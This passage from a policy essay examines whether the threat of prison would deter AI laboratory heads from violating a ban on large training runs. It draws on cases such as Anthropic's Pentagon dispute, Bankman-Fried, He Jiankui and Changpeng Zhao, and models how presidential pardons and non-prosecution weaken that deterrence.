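The government had a serious argument that it was obeying the law and that a supplier could not dictate how the military used what it bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said Anthropic was endangering critical operations and possibly soldiers. Amodei replied that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data.

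Courts have divided over the case. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and in August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". According to the Daily Journal, Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that this was unlawful retaliation.

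In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained AI could shut down during a military operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, described as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

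Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. The refusal also brought some benefits. Workers at OpenAI and Google publicly supported Amodei, and Altman, one of his fiercest competitors, said he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety. Such praise has commercial value because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the likely losses were so large that it would be cynical to explain the refusal entirely by these benefits.

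The dispute suggests that at least one AI leader will hold to a principle when the government threatens his company with heavy losses, which is a reason to doubt that fines alone would deter someone like him. It is much weaker evidence about prison, because declining to sell on a customer's terms is a contract dispute and Anthropic never admitted to any crime. The company was also defending limits on how others could use its AI, whereas a ban on advanced AI would limit the company itself. And it took its grievance to court, where it won one of its two cases, at least for now, and a leader with a reasonable chance of winning in court has less reason to break the law.

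### Sam Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried did commit crimes, and he reasoned about risk much like the calculating leader in the earlier examples. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he was making money to give it away. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and everything on it and a 49% chance of destroying both. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840. A person who accepts that game has a utility function with no upper limit, or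 a very high one, and cares little about how likely he is to end up with nothing.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and been his girlfriend, testified at his trial in 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good they produce. She said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into that view. If she was right, he met one of the four conditions for a leader whom prison can't deter, because he permitted himself any act with a good enough expected result. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. But Bankman-Fried had said similar things about risk in public before anyone accused him of a crime.

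Bankman-Fried let his trading firm spend money that belonged to FTX's customers. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, which carried a maximum of 110 years in prison. Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to steal. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024, and his lawyers argued his appeal in November 2025. Unless his sentence is shortened, he will be in prison until about 2044.

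People still disagree about what Sam Bankman-Fried wanted. Prosecutors said he was greedy for wealth and political influence, lived in a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas, and spent customers' money on campaign donations. His lawyers told the judge that he had never cared about possessions and had wanted to reduce suffering. Just after FTX collapsed, a Vox reporter asked him in a private exchange whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed that a lot of it had. He later said he had meant the ways companies polish their image, not his own beliefs.

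The threat of a very long sentence failed to deter Bankman-Fried under either account, which makes the dispute less important for deterrence. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried knew he was committing crimes and made a very bad bet about the chance of getting caught. That fits the nursing home studies, in which detection seemed to matter more than the severity of punishment.

Bankman-Fried's case also fits the mission calculation. If he was sincere, getting caught was disastrous for his cause, since it ended his donations and disgraced the movement he had funded. But that prospect deters only a leader who judges the chance of detection well, and someone who has won several large bets in a row may misjudge it.

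The man resembles the head of an AI laboratory more closely than his crime resembles an illegal training run. Fraud of this kind can grow gradually, and an offender can tell himself that he is borrowing the money and will soon put it back. The head of a laboratory who starts a training run above a fixed legal limit would find it harder to deceive himself this way.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

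The Chinese scientist He Jiankui was racing to create the first gene-edited babies. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally.

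He said he had wanted to help families affected by HIV. The court concluded that he had sought fame and profit and had used forged ethics documents. Both accounts of his motives could be partly true. A scientist can want to prevent a disease and also want to be remembered as the first to do it, and it is easy to imagine someone building transformative AI with similarly mixed motives.

He Jiankui probably did not expect to go to prison. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but set no criminal penalty. He kept the project from the authorities while it was under way, which suggests he thought they might stop it. Then he publicized it in online videos and defended it at a scientific conference in Hong Kong, where he said he was proud. He would probably have stayed quiet if he had expected a prison sentence. He seems to have thought people would accept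 what he had done once they saw healthy children.

He Jiankui never faced a clear threat of prison, so we can learn little from his case about how one would work. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, through an amendment to the criminal code that took effect in March 2021. The most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison.

He Jiankui's conduct after his release in April 2022 is evidence about specific deterrence. He returned to gene editing, at first to seek treatments for muscular dystrophy, and told an interviewer that he had acted too quickly with the babies. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos again, to protect against Alzheimer's disease, but said he would not implant them and would first need government permission. Prison did not end his interest in the work, though it may have made him more careful about the law. The new criminal offence, or the many officials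 and journalists now watching him, could equally explain his greater caution.

For a ban on AI, the timing matters more than anything He Jiankui did later. The twins were born before the police became involved, and no prison sentence could reverse that. A laboratory head who thinks one successful training run is enough could conclude from He's case that going first means accepting three years in prison.

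### The executives nobody hears about

Musk, Amodei, He and Bankman-Fried are all well known for defying someone or breaking a law. An executive who considers a crime, thinks about prison and drops the idea rarely tells anyone. Famous cases are therefore almost useless for estimating how often threats work.

Suppose 100 executives are tempted to break a law. The threat of prison deters 90 of them, and four of the other ten become famous for breaking it. Now suppose only ten are tempted, the threat deters none of them, and again four become famous. The public hears four stories of defiance in each case, even though the threat deterred 90% of the executives in the first and none in the second.

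Offenders who are never caught are also missing. Leaving them out makes detection look more certain than it is, just as leaving out people who were deterred makes prison look like a weaker deterrent than it is. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out. The same problem affects the cases of Changpeng Zhao and Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who admitted stealing a trade secret. Both later received pardons.

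Four cases are enough to disprove the claims that rich executives never risk arrest for a small gain and that the prospect of decades in prison always stops a person who thinks in expected values. But none of the four combines the conditions an AI ban would create, in which a leader knows he faces a long sentence under a clear law, believes the police could catch him in time, and thinks humanity's future depends on his going ahead.

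Better evidence would need to start with everyone subject to a rule, including the people who obeyed it, as Braithwaite and Makkai did with nursing home directors. If a ban on large training runs ever passes, researchers could list the laboratories that are able to break it as of the day it takes effect, and follow all of them. Internal emails about cancelled projects would be especially useful, since they might record what executives feared.

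## How the hope of a pardon weakens the threat

How much executives fear a prison sentence depends partly on how much of it they expect to serve. The president of the United States can use clemency to undo the punishment for any federal crime. A pardon forgives the offence, while a commutation shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction standing. The American AI bill would create federal crimes, so a laboratory head who expected clemency from a friendly president could hope to serve far less than the 20-year maximum, or no time. He would probably think first of Changpeng Zhao, though Zhao's pardon spared him less than people often assume.

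### Zhao's bet

Zhao founded Binance in 2017, and within a year it was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Because it served Americans, the law required it to identify its customers, watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions, but it never filed a report.

Prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) that Zhao had told his staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" and had boasted that Binance would not have grown so big if it had obeyed American law. In 2018 a consultant offered the company several options, from "low-risk" full compliance to "high-risk" carrying on as before. At Zhao's direction, Binance chose an option in between that still broke the law.

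On recorded calls in June 2019, Zhao and other executives worked out how to announce that Binance was blocking Americans while secretly keeping the most profitable ones. About 11,000 VIP customers brought in 70% of Binance's trading revenue, and roughly a third of them were American. Employees helped these customers open new accounts that hid their American connections. The prosecutors concluded that Zhao had bet on not getting caught, and on a light punishment if he was. They wanted a long sentence, so they had a reason to make the crime look calculated, but the recordings support their conclusion.

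Binance and its chief executive, Zhao, both pleaded guilty on November 21, 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, $2.5 billion of it in forfeiture and the rest as a fine. Zhao admitted one count of wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He resigned and accepted a personal fine of $50 million.

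That offence carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors calculated that federal sentencing guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months, but asked for 36 because of the scale of the crime. In April 2024, Judge Richard Jones gave Zhao four months. GeekWire's *Inside the Seattle courtroom where Binance's founder received a controversial prison sentence* reports that Jones was "deeply troubled" by the remark about forgiveness, but credited Zhao for admitting guilt and for his charitable work. Zhao had also come voluntarily from the United Arab Emirates, which had no extradition agreement with the United States, and his lawyers argued that a harsh sentence would discourage others from doing the same. He kept his stake in Binance and a fortune of about $33 billion.

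Zhao thus avoided most of the possible punishment before any president helped him, because his four-month sentence was one-thirtieth of the ten-year maximum. If a laboratory head expected to serve the same fraction of a 20-year maximum, he would expect eight months in prison, and the expected punishment in the first worked example would fall from 0.15 units to 0.005. This calculation shows how far the sentence an executive expects can be from the maximum. It is not a forecast, because judges would have different guidelines for a new AI offence, and Sam Bankman-Fried got 25 years out of a possible 110.

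### What the pardon gave back

Zhao finished his sentence, served in a low-security prison and a halfway house, in September 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, too late to spare him any time in custody, but the pardon gave him back a clean record and better prospects. FactCheck.org's *Addressing Trump's Claims About the Pardon of Binance Founder* (2025) reports that analysts thought the pardon would probably allow him to return to the company. Weiss (2025), in *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*, noted that it did not appear to cover Binance itself. Within hours of the pardon, Zhao was signalling new ambitions for the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance's CZ Prepares for Second Act as Trump Wipes Slate Clean* (2025).

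Zhao's pardon might not reassure a profit-motivated executive much, since Zhao still went to prison. It might reassure a mission-driven leader more, because he most fears losing his place in the project.

Zhao's case is not evidence that the hope of a pardon leads executives to break the law. He committed his offence between 2017 and 2022, when Trump was still sceptical of cryptocurrency, so he could hardly have planned on this pardon. He presumably had forgiveness from regulators in mind. Later executives, however, can take his pardon into account.

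The lesson executives draw from Trump's pardon of Changpeng Zhao will depend on why they think he granted it. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". She added that there were no allegations of fraud and no identifiable victims (Weissert, 2025, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*). The White House could also point out that Judge Jones had rejected the prosecutors' request for a three-year sentence. But the Justice Department began investigating Binance in 2018, during Trump's first term.

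Critics pointed to World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. FactCheck.org cites a Bloomberg report that Binance helped write the original code for the venture's digital dollar, USD1. An investment firm from the United Arab Emirates then used USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance. Weissert reports that Trump's financial disclosures showed more than $57 million in income from World Liberty the previous year.

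Zhao denied reports that the Trumps were negotiating to buy part of Binance's American arm (McGrath, 2025, *Binance founder 'CZ' denies report of Trump investment, pardon campaign*). Leavitt said that neither the president nor his family had ever had a conflict of interest. Seven senators nonetheless wrote that the pardon signaled to executives that they could commit crimes with impunity if they enriched Trump enough. Dan Kobil, a law professor who studies clemency, told FactCheck.org that the business ties made the pardon "look like a reward".

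If Kobil is right, a rich executive can hope to earn a pardon. The White House's account would give hope to an executive whose industry the president thinks prosecutors have persecuted. Either account might encourage the head of an AI laboratory. When asked about Zhao, Trump also told CBS News that he cared about only one thing: "Will we be No. 1 in crypto?" He has similarly described superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

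### Pardons that came before prison

Anthony Levandowski is a better example than Zhao of a technologist who avoided prison. He worked on self-driving cars at Google and left to start a company that Uber bought in 2016. He admitted stealing a trade secret from Google, and in August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months.

His lawyers had asked for a year of home confinement and 12 speeches to young engineers about his mistake. According to Courthouse News, Alsup replied that letting him off with probation would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer" to steal secrets worth billions. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that he would start his sentence once the risk from Covid-19 had subsided. Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any time.

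The White House statement explaining the pardon quoted Alsup's description of Levandowski as a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs". Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski* reproduces the statement, which also names the investor Peter Thiel and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey among Levandowski's supporters. Alsup had worried about encouraging brilliant engineers to break the law, but the White House cited Levandowski's brilliance as a reason to pardon him. The head of a leading AI laboratory could make the same case, and it would be stronger if the country were in a race with China.

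A pardon does not cancel a private debt. Tech Brew's *Self-driving Engineer Anthony Levandowski Receives Presidential Pardon* (2021) points out that Levandowski, despite his pardon, owed Google's parent company $179 million after a private arbitration.

Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck maker Nikola, also avoided prison. One of his promotional videos appeared to show a truck driving under its own power, but it was rolling down a hill. A jury convicted him of fraud in October 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to four years, but he stayed free on bail while he appealed. Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

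In *Pardons, Inc.*, a partisan staff report from August 2026, House Judiciary Democrats used Milton's case to argue that clemency was for sale. They noted that he and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to committees supporting Trump's campaign and its allies before the 2024 election. Trump and his aides say that he pardons people whom a politicized Justice Department treated unfairly. Trump's critics can show that donors got pardons, but showing that they got them because of the donations is much harder.

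In other cases, clemency came at different stages. David Gentile, a private equity executive, was serving a seven-year sentence for defrauding investors when Trump commuted it. Timothy Leiweke, a sports arena developer, was awaiting trial for allegedly rigging the bidding for an arena when Trump pardoned him.

| Recipient | When clemency came | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Changpeng Zhao | 13 months after his sentence ended | Four months |
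| David Gentile | Less than two weeks into a seven-year term | Under two weeks |
| Anthony Levandowski | After sentencing, before an 18-month term | None |
| Trevor Milton | After sentencing, during his appeal | None |
| Timothy Leiweke | After indictment, before trial | None |

A president can also pardon people before anyone charges them. Joe Biden did so on his last day in office, in January 2025, when he pardoned members of his family, the medical adviser Anthony Fauci and the retired general Mark Milley. JURIST's *Biden issues 11th-hour pardons to Fauci, Milley, family members* (2025) reports that he also pardoned members and staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. These pardons show that a president can spare someone the investigation and trial as well as the sentence. They are not evidence of leniency towards criminals, because the recipients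 had reason to fear retribution from Trump.

A pardon can cover only crimes already committed. A departing president could pardon the head of an AI lab for starting an illegal training run, but if he kept it running the day after the pardon, the new administration could prosecute him for continuing it.

Trump has also given clemency to companies, and the House Judiciary Democrats believe he is the first president to do so. In March 2025 he pardoned the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and the company, which a court had fined $100 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. He also cancelled the financial penalties that Ozy Media, a digital publisher, owed for defrauding investors. An AI company facing dissolution could hope for clemency too, at least if a court had ordered the dissolution as punishment for a federal crime.

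### How common clemency is

Presidential pardons favoured white-collar offenders long before Trump. *Clemency Favors White Collar Offenders, New Study Shows* (Bantz, 2026) describes an unfinished study by Todd Haugh, a former defence lawyer who teaches at Indiana University. Haugh's group sorted pardons since 1989 by type of crime and left out mass pardons, such as those for the Capitol riot, because they would have distorted the figures.

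On average, more than half of all pardons went to white-collar offenders. Their share was 57% under George H. W. Bush, about 60% under Bill Clinton, about 50% under George W. Bush and nearly 52% under Barack Obama. It reached 70% in Trump's first term and was a fairly ordinary 55% (49 of 89 pardons) in the first year of his second.

The number of pardons and the sums of money are less ordinary. In *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions*, written for NBC News, Auston-Babcock and Shannon (2026) counted 88 pardons by Trump over roughly the same year, more than Biden granted in four years. Courts had ordered the recipients to pay over $298 million in fines and restitution (compensation for victims). The total was $2.5 million for the people Obama pardoned in eight years and just under $700,000 for those Biden pardoned. It is unclear how much of the $298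 million the offenders had already paid.

The House Judiciary Democrats put the cost of Trump's second-term clemency at nearly $1.7 billion. Their total is higher partly because they also count forfeitures and commuted sentences. About two-fifths of it is $695.2 million that prosecutors had sought from Milton but no judge had yet ordered him to pay. The report also contains some errors, such as placing Zhao's prison term in 2023, so it is safer to use for individual cases than for the total.

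By contrast, only about a quarter of commutations go to white-collar offenders. Douglas Berman, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bantz that such offenders usually get shorter sentences and so need early release less. They may want a pardon to remove the other consequences of a conviction, such as the loss of a professional licence. Zhao fits this description. An executive with 20 years to serve would care much more about early release.

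These figures show what share of pardons went to white-collar offenders, but not how likely a convicted executive is to receive clemency, which is what a laboratory head would want to know. The chance is small for an ordinary applicant, since nearly 14,000 applications were pending in the summer of 2026, according to the House Judiciary Democrats.

But the head of a large AI company would have far more money to spend on a pardon request than an ordinary applicant. The same report cites a Reuters investigation that identified 290 people who had lobbied for 197 successful requests, and says that intermediaries with access to the president's circle charged up to $2 million. Such an executive could easily pay that. Auston-Babcock and Shannon note that the White House paused the process to tighten its review after senior officials worried that pardons had become a lucrative business for lobbyists.

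### Adding clemency to the calculation

Let c be the chance that a president cancels the punishment before the offender serves any of it. The expected cost of prison is then the original 0.15 units multiplied by (1 − c). If c is 0.4, the cost is

0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.09 units

If c is 0.7, the expected penalty falls to 0.045, slightly less than the 0.05 units the profit-motivated executive expects to gain, so he breaks the law. The threat no longer deters him once he puts the chance of a pardon above two in three.

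The calculating leader who divided his expected gain by ten to allow for error is easier to tempt. He stands to gain 0.1 units, so a chance of a pardon just above one in three is enough to change his mind. The leader who expects to gain a full unit would break the law even with no hope of a pardon.

Legislators could try to compensate with longer sentences. If every year in prison hurts equally, restoring the original threat would take a sentence of 33 years when c is 0.4 and 67 years when c is 0.7, and 67 years is longer than most executives have left to live. Alternatively, the government could raise the chance of conviction from 15% to 25% when c is 0.4, or to 50% when c is 0.7. A good inspection system might achieve 25%, but 50% would be very ambitious for secret training runs.

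A leader who cares only about his mission values a pardon only if it returns him to the project. Suppose he expects it to halve the mission's ten-point loss if he is caught. He then breaks the law when 5(1 − q) > 5q, where q is again the chance of detection. This means he breaks it whenever that chance is below one in two, up from one in three without the hope of a pardon.

The table shows how both calculations change if a pardon comes immediately and undoes all the damage to the mission.

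| Chance of a pardon | Expected cost of prison | Chance of detection needed to deter the mission-only leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 63% |

Pardons rarely undo all the damage. Zhao spent nearly two years out of his job before Trump pardoned him, and Binance continued under another chief executive. A leader who expects transformative AI within two or three years could miss the decisive period even if a president eventually pardoned him.

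A pardon also does little about penalties that the authorities have already carried out. Jason Galanis, a financier whom Trump granted clemency in March 2025, asked for the return of $2 million he had paid towards his victims' losses. According to the House Judiciary Democrats, a federal court quickly refused. The destruction of an illegal AI model under the British draft would likewise be harder to undo through clemency than a prison sentence, because a president could release the model's maker but could not give him the model back.

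Clemency can also make the same law much harsher for some people than for others. Someone who gets on well with the president might put his chance of a pardon at 0.7, while someone in Dario Amodei's position after his dispute with the Pentagon might put it near zero. For identical charges, the expected penalty from prison would be 0.045 units for the first and 0.15 for the second. If laboratory heads think this way, the threat of prison will have the least effect on those with the most influence in Washington.

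Pardons may also make conviction less likely. ABA Journal's *These prosecutors spent years on cases; then Trump granted pardons* reports that more than half a dozen experienced prosecutors thought Trump's clemency had made people in the Justice Department less confident that long investigations would lead to punishment. One of them had helped convict a Virginia sheriff of taking bribes, and Trump pardoned the sheriff the day before he was due in prison. If discouraged prosecutors brought fewer difficult cases and the chance of conviction after detection fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected cost would be 0.072 units with a 0.4 chance of clemency. But John Keller, who used to run the department's public corruption section, said that prosecutors do not let the possibility of a pardon affect how they approach a case.

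### Evidence that expected clemency changes behaviour

There seems to be no study of whether the prospect of a presidential pardon makes executives more willing to break the law. The best-known research on clemency and crime concerns ordinary prisoners in Italy.

In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon that took up to three years off most prisoners' sentences, and more than 20,000 people soon went free. A released prisoner who committed another serious offence within five years would have to serve the forgiven time on top of the new sentence. Someone released two years early therefore faced two extra years in prison for such an offence, compared with one month for someone released a month early.

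Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova used these differences in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009) and found that each extra month of suspended time reduced the chance of reoffending within seven months by 0.16 percentage points. At that rate, an extra year would reduce it by about two points. This is good evidence that ordinary offenders respond to the length of a sentence, because the extra time depended largely on when each person happened to enter prison.

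But the study does not show what happens when people expect clemency. The condition attached to the Italian pardon raised the penalty for a later offence, whereas a president's unconditional pardon does not. The people in the study had also already been to prison and were deciding whether to offend again. A laboratory head would be deciding whether to offend for the first time, in the hope that a president would pardon him afterwards.

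Still, the Italian design suggests how clemency could weaken deterrence less. American presidents can also attach conditions to clemency. A president could release an AI executive on the condition that he do no further work on advanced systems, which would shorten his time in prison without letting him return to his project.

Some people have broken the law again after receiving unconditional clemency. Eliyahu Weinstein was serving 24 years for two investment frauds when Trump commuted his sentence in January 2021. He soon started a third fraud, took $44 million from investors, and was sentenced to 37 years. Trump commuted Adriana Camberos's sentence at the same time. She then committed another fraud, and Trump pardoned her for it in January 2026. The House Judiciary Democrats say that at least 97 of the nearly 1,600 people pardoned over the Capitol riot have since been arrested for or convicted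 of new crimes.

These cases are weak evidence that clemency encourages crime. Weinstein committed his second fraud while awaiting trial for the first, years before his commutation, so he was evidently willing to reoffend without clemency. The figure of 97 would be stronger evidence if we could compare it with the figure for similar rioters who served their full sentences. All of these people reoffended after clemency, so their cases show at most a loss of specific deterrence.

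David Gentile's case comes closer to showing that offenders anticipate clemency. According to the House Judiciary Democrats, he told other inmates during his few days in prison that he expected to get out with the help of a priest who knew Trump. He did get out, but there is no sign that he expected to be freed when he was defrauding investors. Pardons may well have made convicted executives more hopeful of clemency, but it is still unknown whether they have changed how executives behave before they are caught.

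### How much can an executive count on a president?

Pardons may not weaken deterrence very much, because nobody can rely on getting one. Zhao's supporters lobbied for months. In January 2026 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, was still asking for clemency after more than two years in prison. A cautious executive would not risk 20 years in prison in the hope of a favour from a politician. But the executives most likely to break the law may be the ones who overestimate their chances of a pardon, and every famous case makes that mistake easier to make.

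Pardons can also be slow. Suppose the offender has to serve four years of a 20-year sentence before a sympathetic president takes office. Clemency then removes only four-fifths of the punishment, and with a 0.4 chance of receiving it the expected cost is

0.15 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.102 units

That is just enough to deter the leader who stands to gain 0.1. With a 0.7 chance, the loss of 0.066 units is enough to deter the profit-motivated executive again. A pardon weakens the threat most when the offender expects it before he goes to prison, as happened with Levandowski and Milton.

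An executive also can't know who will be president when he needs a pardon. Trump opposes a ban and leaves office in January 2029, so a violator would probably depend on one of his successors. The case against Binance took five years from the start of the investigation to the guilty pleas. If an investigation of a secret training run began in 2028 and took as long, the case would reach court in 2033, after two more presidential elections. By then the president could well be someone who campaigned for the ban.

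A longer sentence gives a prisoner more chances at clemency because it spans more presidential terms. Twenty years covers five. If he has a 10% chance of clemency in each term, his chance of getting it at some point is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But much of that chance comes after he has served most of his sentence. A leader who wants to help build transformative AI would gain little from a pardon in his fifteenth year in prison.

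Some of the punishment comes before any sentence. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites research suggesting that a federal prosecution is itself a powerful deterrent for people with comfortable lives and good reputations, because of the embarrassment, legal bills and years of uncertainty. A pardon after conviction undoes none of this, but a pardon granted before any charges, like those Biden gave on his last day in office, would prevent most of it.

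### The case for mercy

Presidents need the power to forgive because courts sometimes punish people too harshly. Cato's article gives the example of Angela Reynolds, a grandmother whom Trump released after she served 11 years of a 23-year sentence for distributing drugs. The article suggests Trump may sincerely think very long sentences are wrong for people who have not physically hurt anyone. He has shown mercy to his supporters and also to Democrats, such as Congressman Henry Cuellar, who with his wife faced up to 82 years in prison if convicted on every count.

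Biden, like Trump, granted clemency for serious fraud. Kobil told FactCheck.org that Biden cut several years from the sentence of Eric Bloom, who stole more than $665 million from investors. Bloom was one of about 1,500 nonviolent prisoners already confined at home during the pandemic, and his conviction remained in place.

Cato's article acknowledges that fraud and corruption still need deterring, and criticizes pardons that cancel what offenders owe their victims. It recommends relying less on prison and more on civil penalties, such as barring offenders from an industry or from company boards. It also cites the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues as showing that the likelihood of getting caught deters corporate crime much better than severe penalties do, but the average effects in that review are too weak to support a claim that strong.

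If legislators took this advice, a ban on advanced AI might carry a shorter sentence, which could make the threat more credible. A president would have less reason to see the punishment as excessive. Jurors might also be more willing to convict, since research cited in Cato's article suggests they hesitate when they know a penalty is harsh. Suppose a ten-year sentence counts as half a unit of pain and the chance of clemency is only 0.1. At the original odds of conviction, the expected pain is 0.0675 units, compared with 0.045 units for a 20-year sentence with a 0.7 chance of clemency. If jurors also convicted 70% of the people detected instead of 50%, the expected pain would rise to 0.0945 units, slightly above that of a 20-year sentence with a 0.4 chance of clemency. It is unknown whether halving a sentence would change presidents' and jurors' decisions that much. A shorter sentence also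 wouldn't stop a president from pardoning an executive simply because the president thought the country needed that executive to win the race.

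## Political protection without a pardon, and prosecutions a president cannot stop

A president who thinks the country needs a particular executive to win the AI race can protect him before any conviction, without a pardon. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, and they can decline to investigate, drop a case or stop enforcing a law. For a mission-driven leader, this protection is worth more than a pardon because it also spares him the raid, the indictment and the months away from his project.

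Suppose a leader facing the odds in the first worked example thinks prosecutors would act on only one in five violations they detect at a company the president likes. The expected loss from prison falls from 0.15 units to 0.03, too little to deter even the profit-motivated executive. The effect on the mission calculation is larger, because the leader still gains his five points if the authorities find his secret training run and leave it alone. Even if detection were certain, his expected gain would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so no amount of inspection could deter him.

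### Escaping before trial

The simplest way to protect an executive without a pardon is not to investigate. Complex cases need trained staff, and City AM's *Donald Trump ushers in 2026 with series of white-collar pardons* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress accuse Trump of moving more than 25,000 people from work on fraud, tax evasion and money laundering to immigration enforcement. The accusation does not concern AI, but a case about a secret training run would need similar investigators.

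Prosecutors can also drop a case after bringing it. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, partly because the case was distracting him from helping with immigration enforcement. Several prosecutors resigned in protest. Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges in April and wrote that the request smacked of a bargain, which Adams and the department denied. In November another judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed a fraud charge against Boeing over two fatal crashes, again at the department's request, although he did not think this served the public interest. Neither case involved AI, but both show how little judges can do once the government no longer wants to prosecute. The department argued that the government needed Adams's help, an argument that would apply even more strongly to the head of an AI laboratory.

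A change of policy can protect a whole class of offenders. Trump paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it four months later with narrower priorities. According to City AM, lawyers for Tim Leissner, a former Goldman Sachs banker who had pleaded guilty in a bribery scandal, argued that he deserved clemency because the government had suspended such prosecutions. Official policy on AI has become stricter. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that an executive order of June 2, 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

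A president can also claim that national security requires him not to enforce a law. With votes from both parties, Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. Attorney General Pam Bondi then wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by carrying the app and that the department was irrevocably giving up any claims against them. She cited the president's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. The law concerned an app rather than advanced AI, and the penalty was a fine of up to $5,000 per user rather than prison. Still, companies ignored the ban for about a year with the government's approval.

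The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, offers a more formal exemption. The act generally protects people from damages and penalties for actions they take to comply with an order issued under it. A president could therefore try to order a friendly laboratory to build a forbidden system. Courts would have to decide whether such an order could override a criminal ban that Congress passed after the act.

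A government that wants to win the race might instead secretly approve a forbidden training run. No example involving AI is known, though such an approval would be classified. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, American phone companies relied on assurances from the Bush administration when they helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without the usual court orders. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. A laboratory head with a similar assurance might not think he was breaking the law.

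### Friends and enemies of the president

AI leaders and companies spend heavily on politics. Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc. in 2025. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are major backers of Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI and raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People often give to politicians they already agree with, and these donations do not show that anyone promised protection in return.

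The companies also lobby over their own liability. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies backed opposing bills there. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), which cites Wired, the bill OpenAI supported would shield developers from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Because of that last condition, a leader who knowingly broke a ban could not count on the shield.

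An executive close to the government has some reason to feel safe from federal prosecutors, but presidents can withdraw their favour. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the 2024 election. In June 2025 the two men quarrelled over a budget bill, and Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. They later made up, but an executive who had broken an AI ban would have been in serious danger of prosecution during such a quarrel. The government could also use the threat of charges to control an executive. The Justice Department wanted to keep the right to charge Adams again, and Judge Ho refused because keeping it would have made the mayor's freedom look dependent on carrying out the administration's immigration policy.

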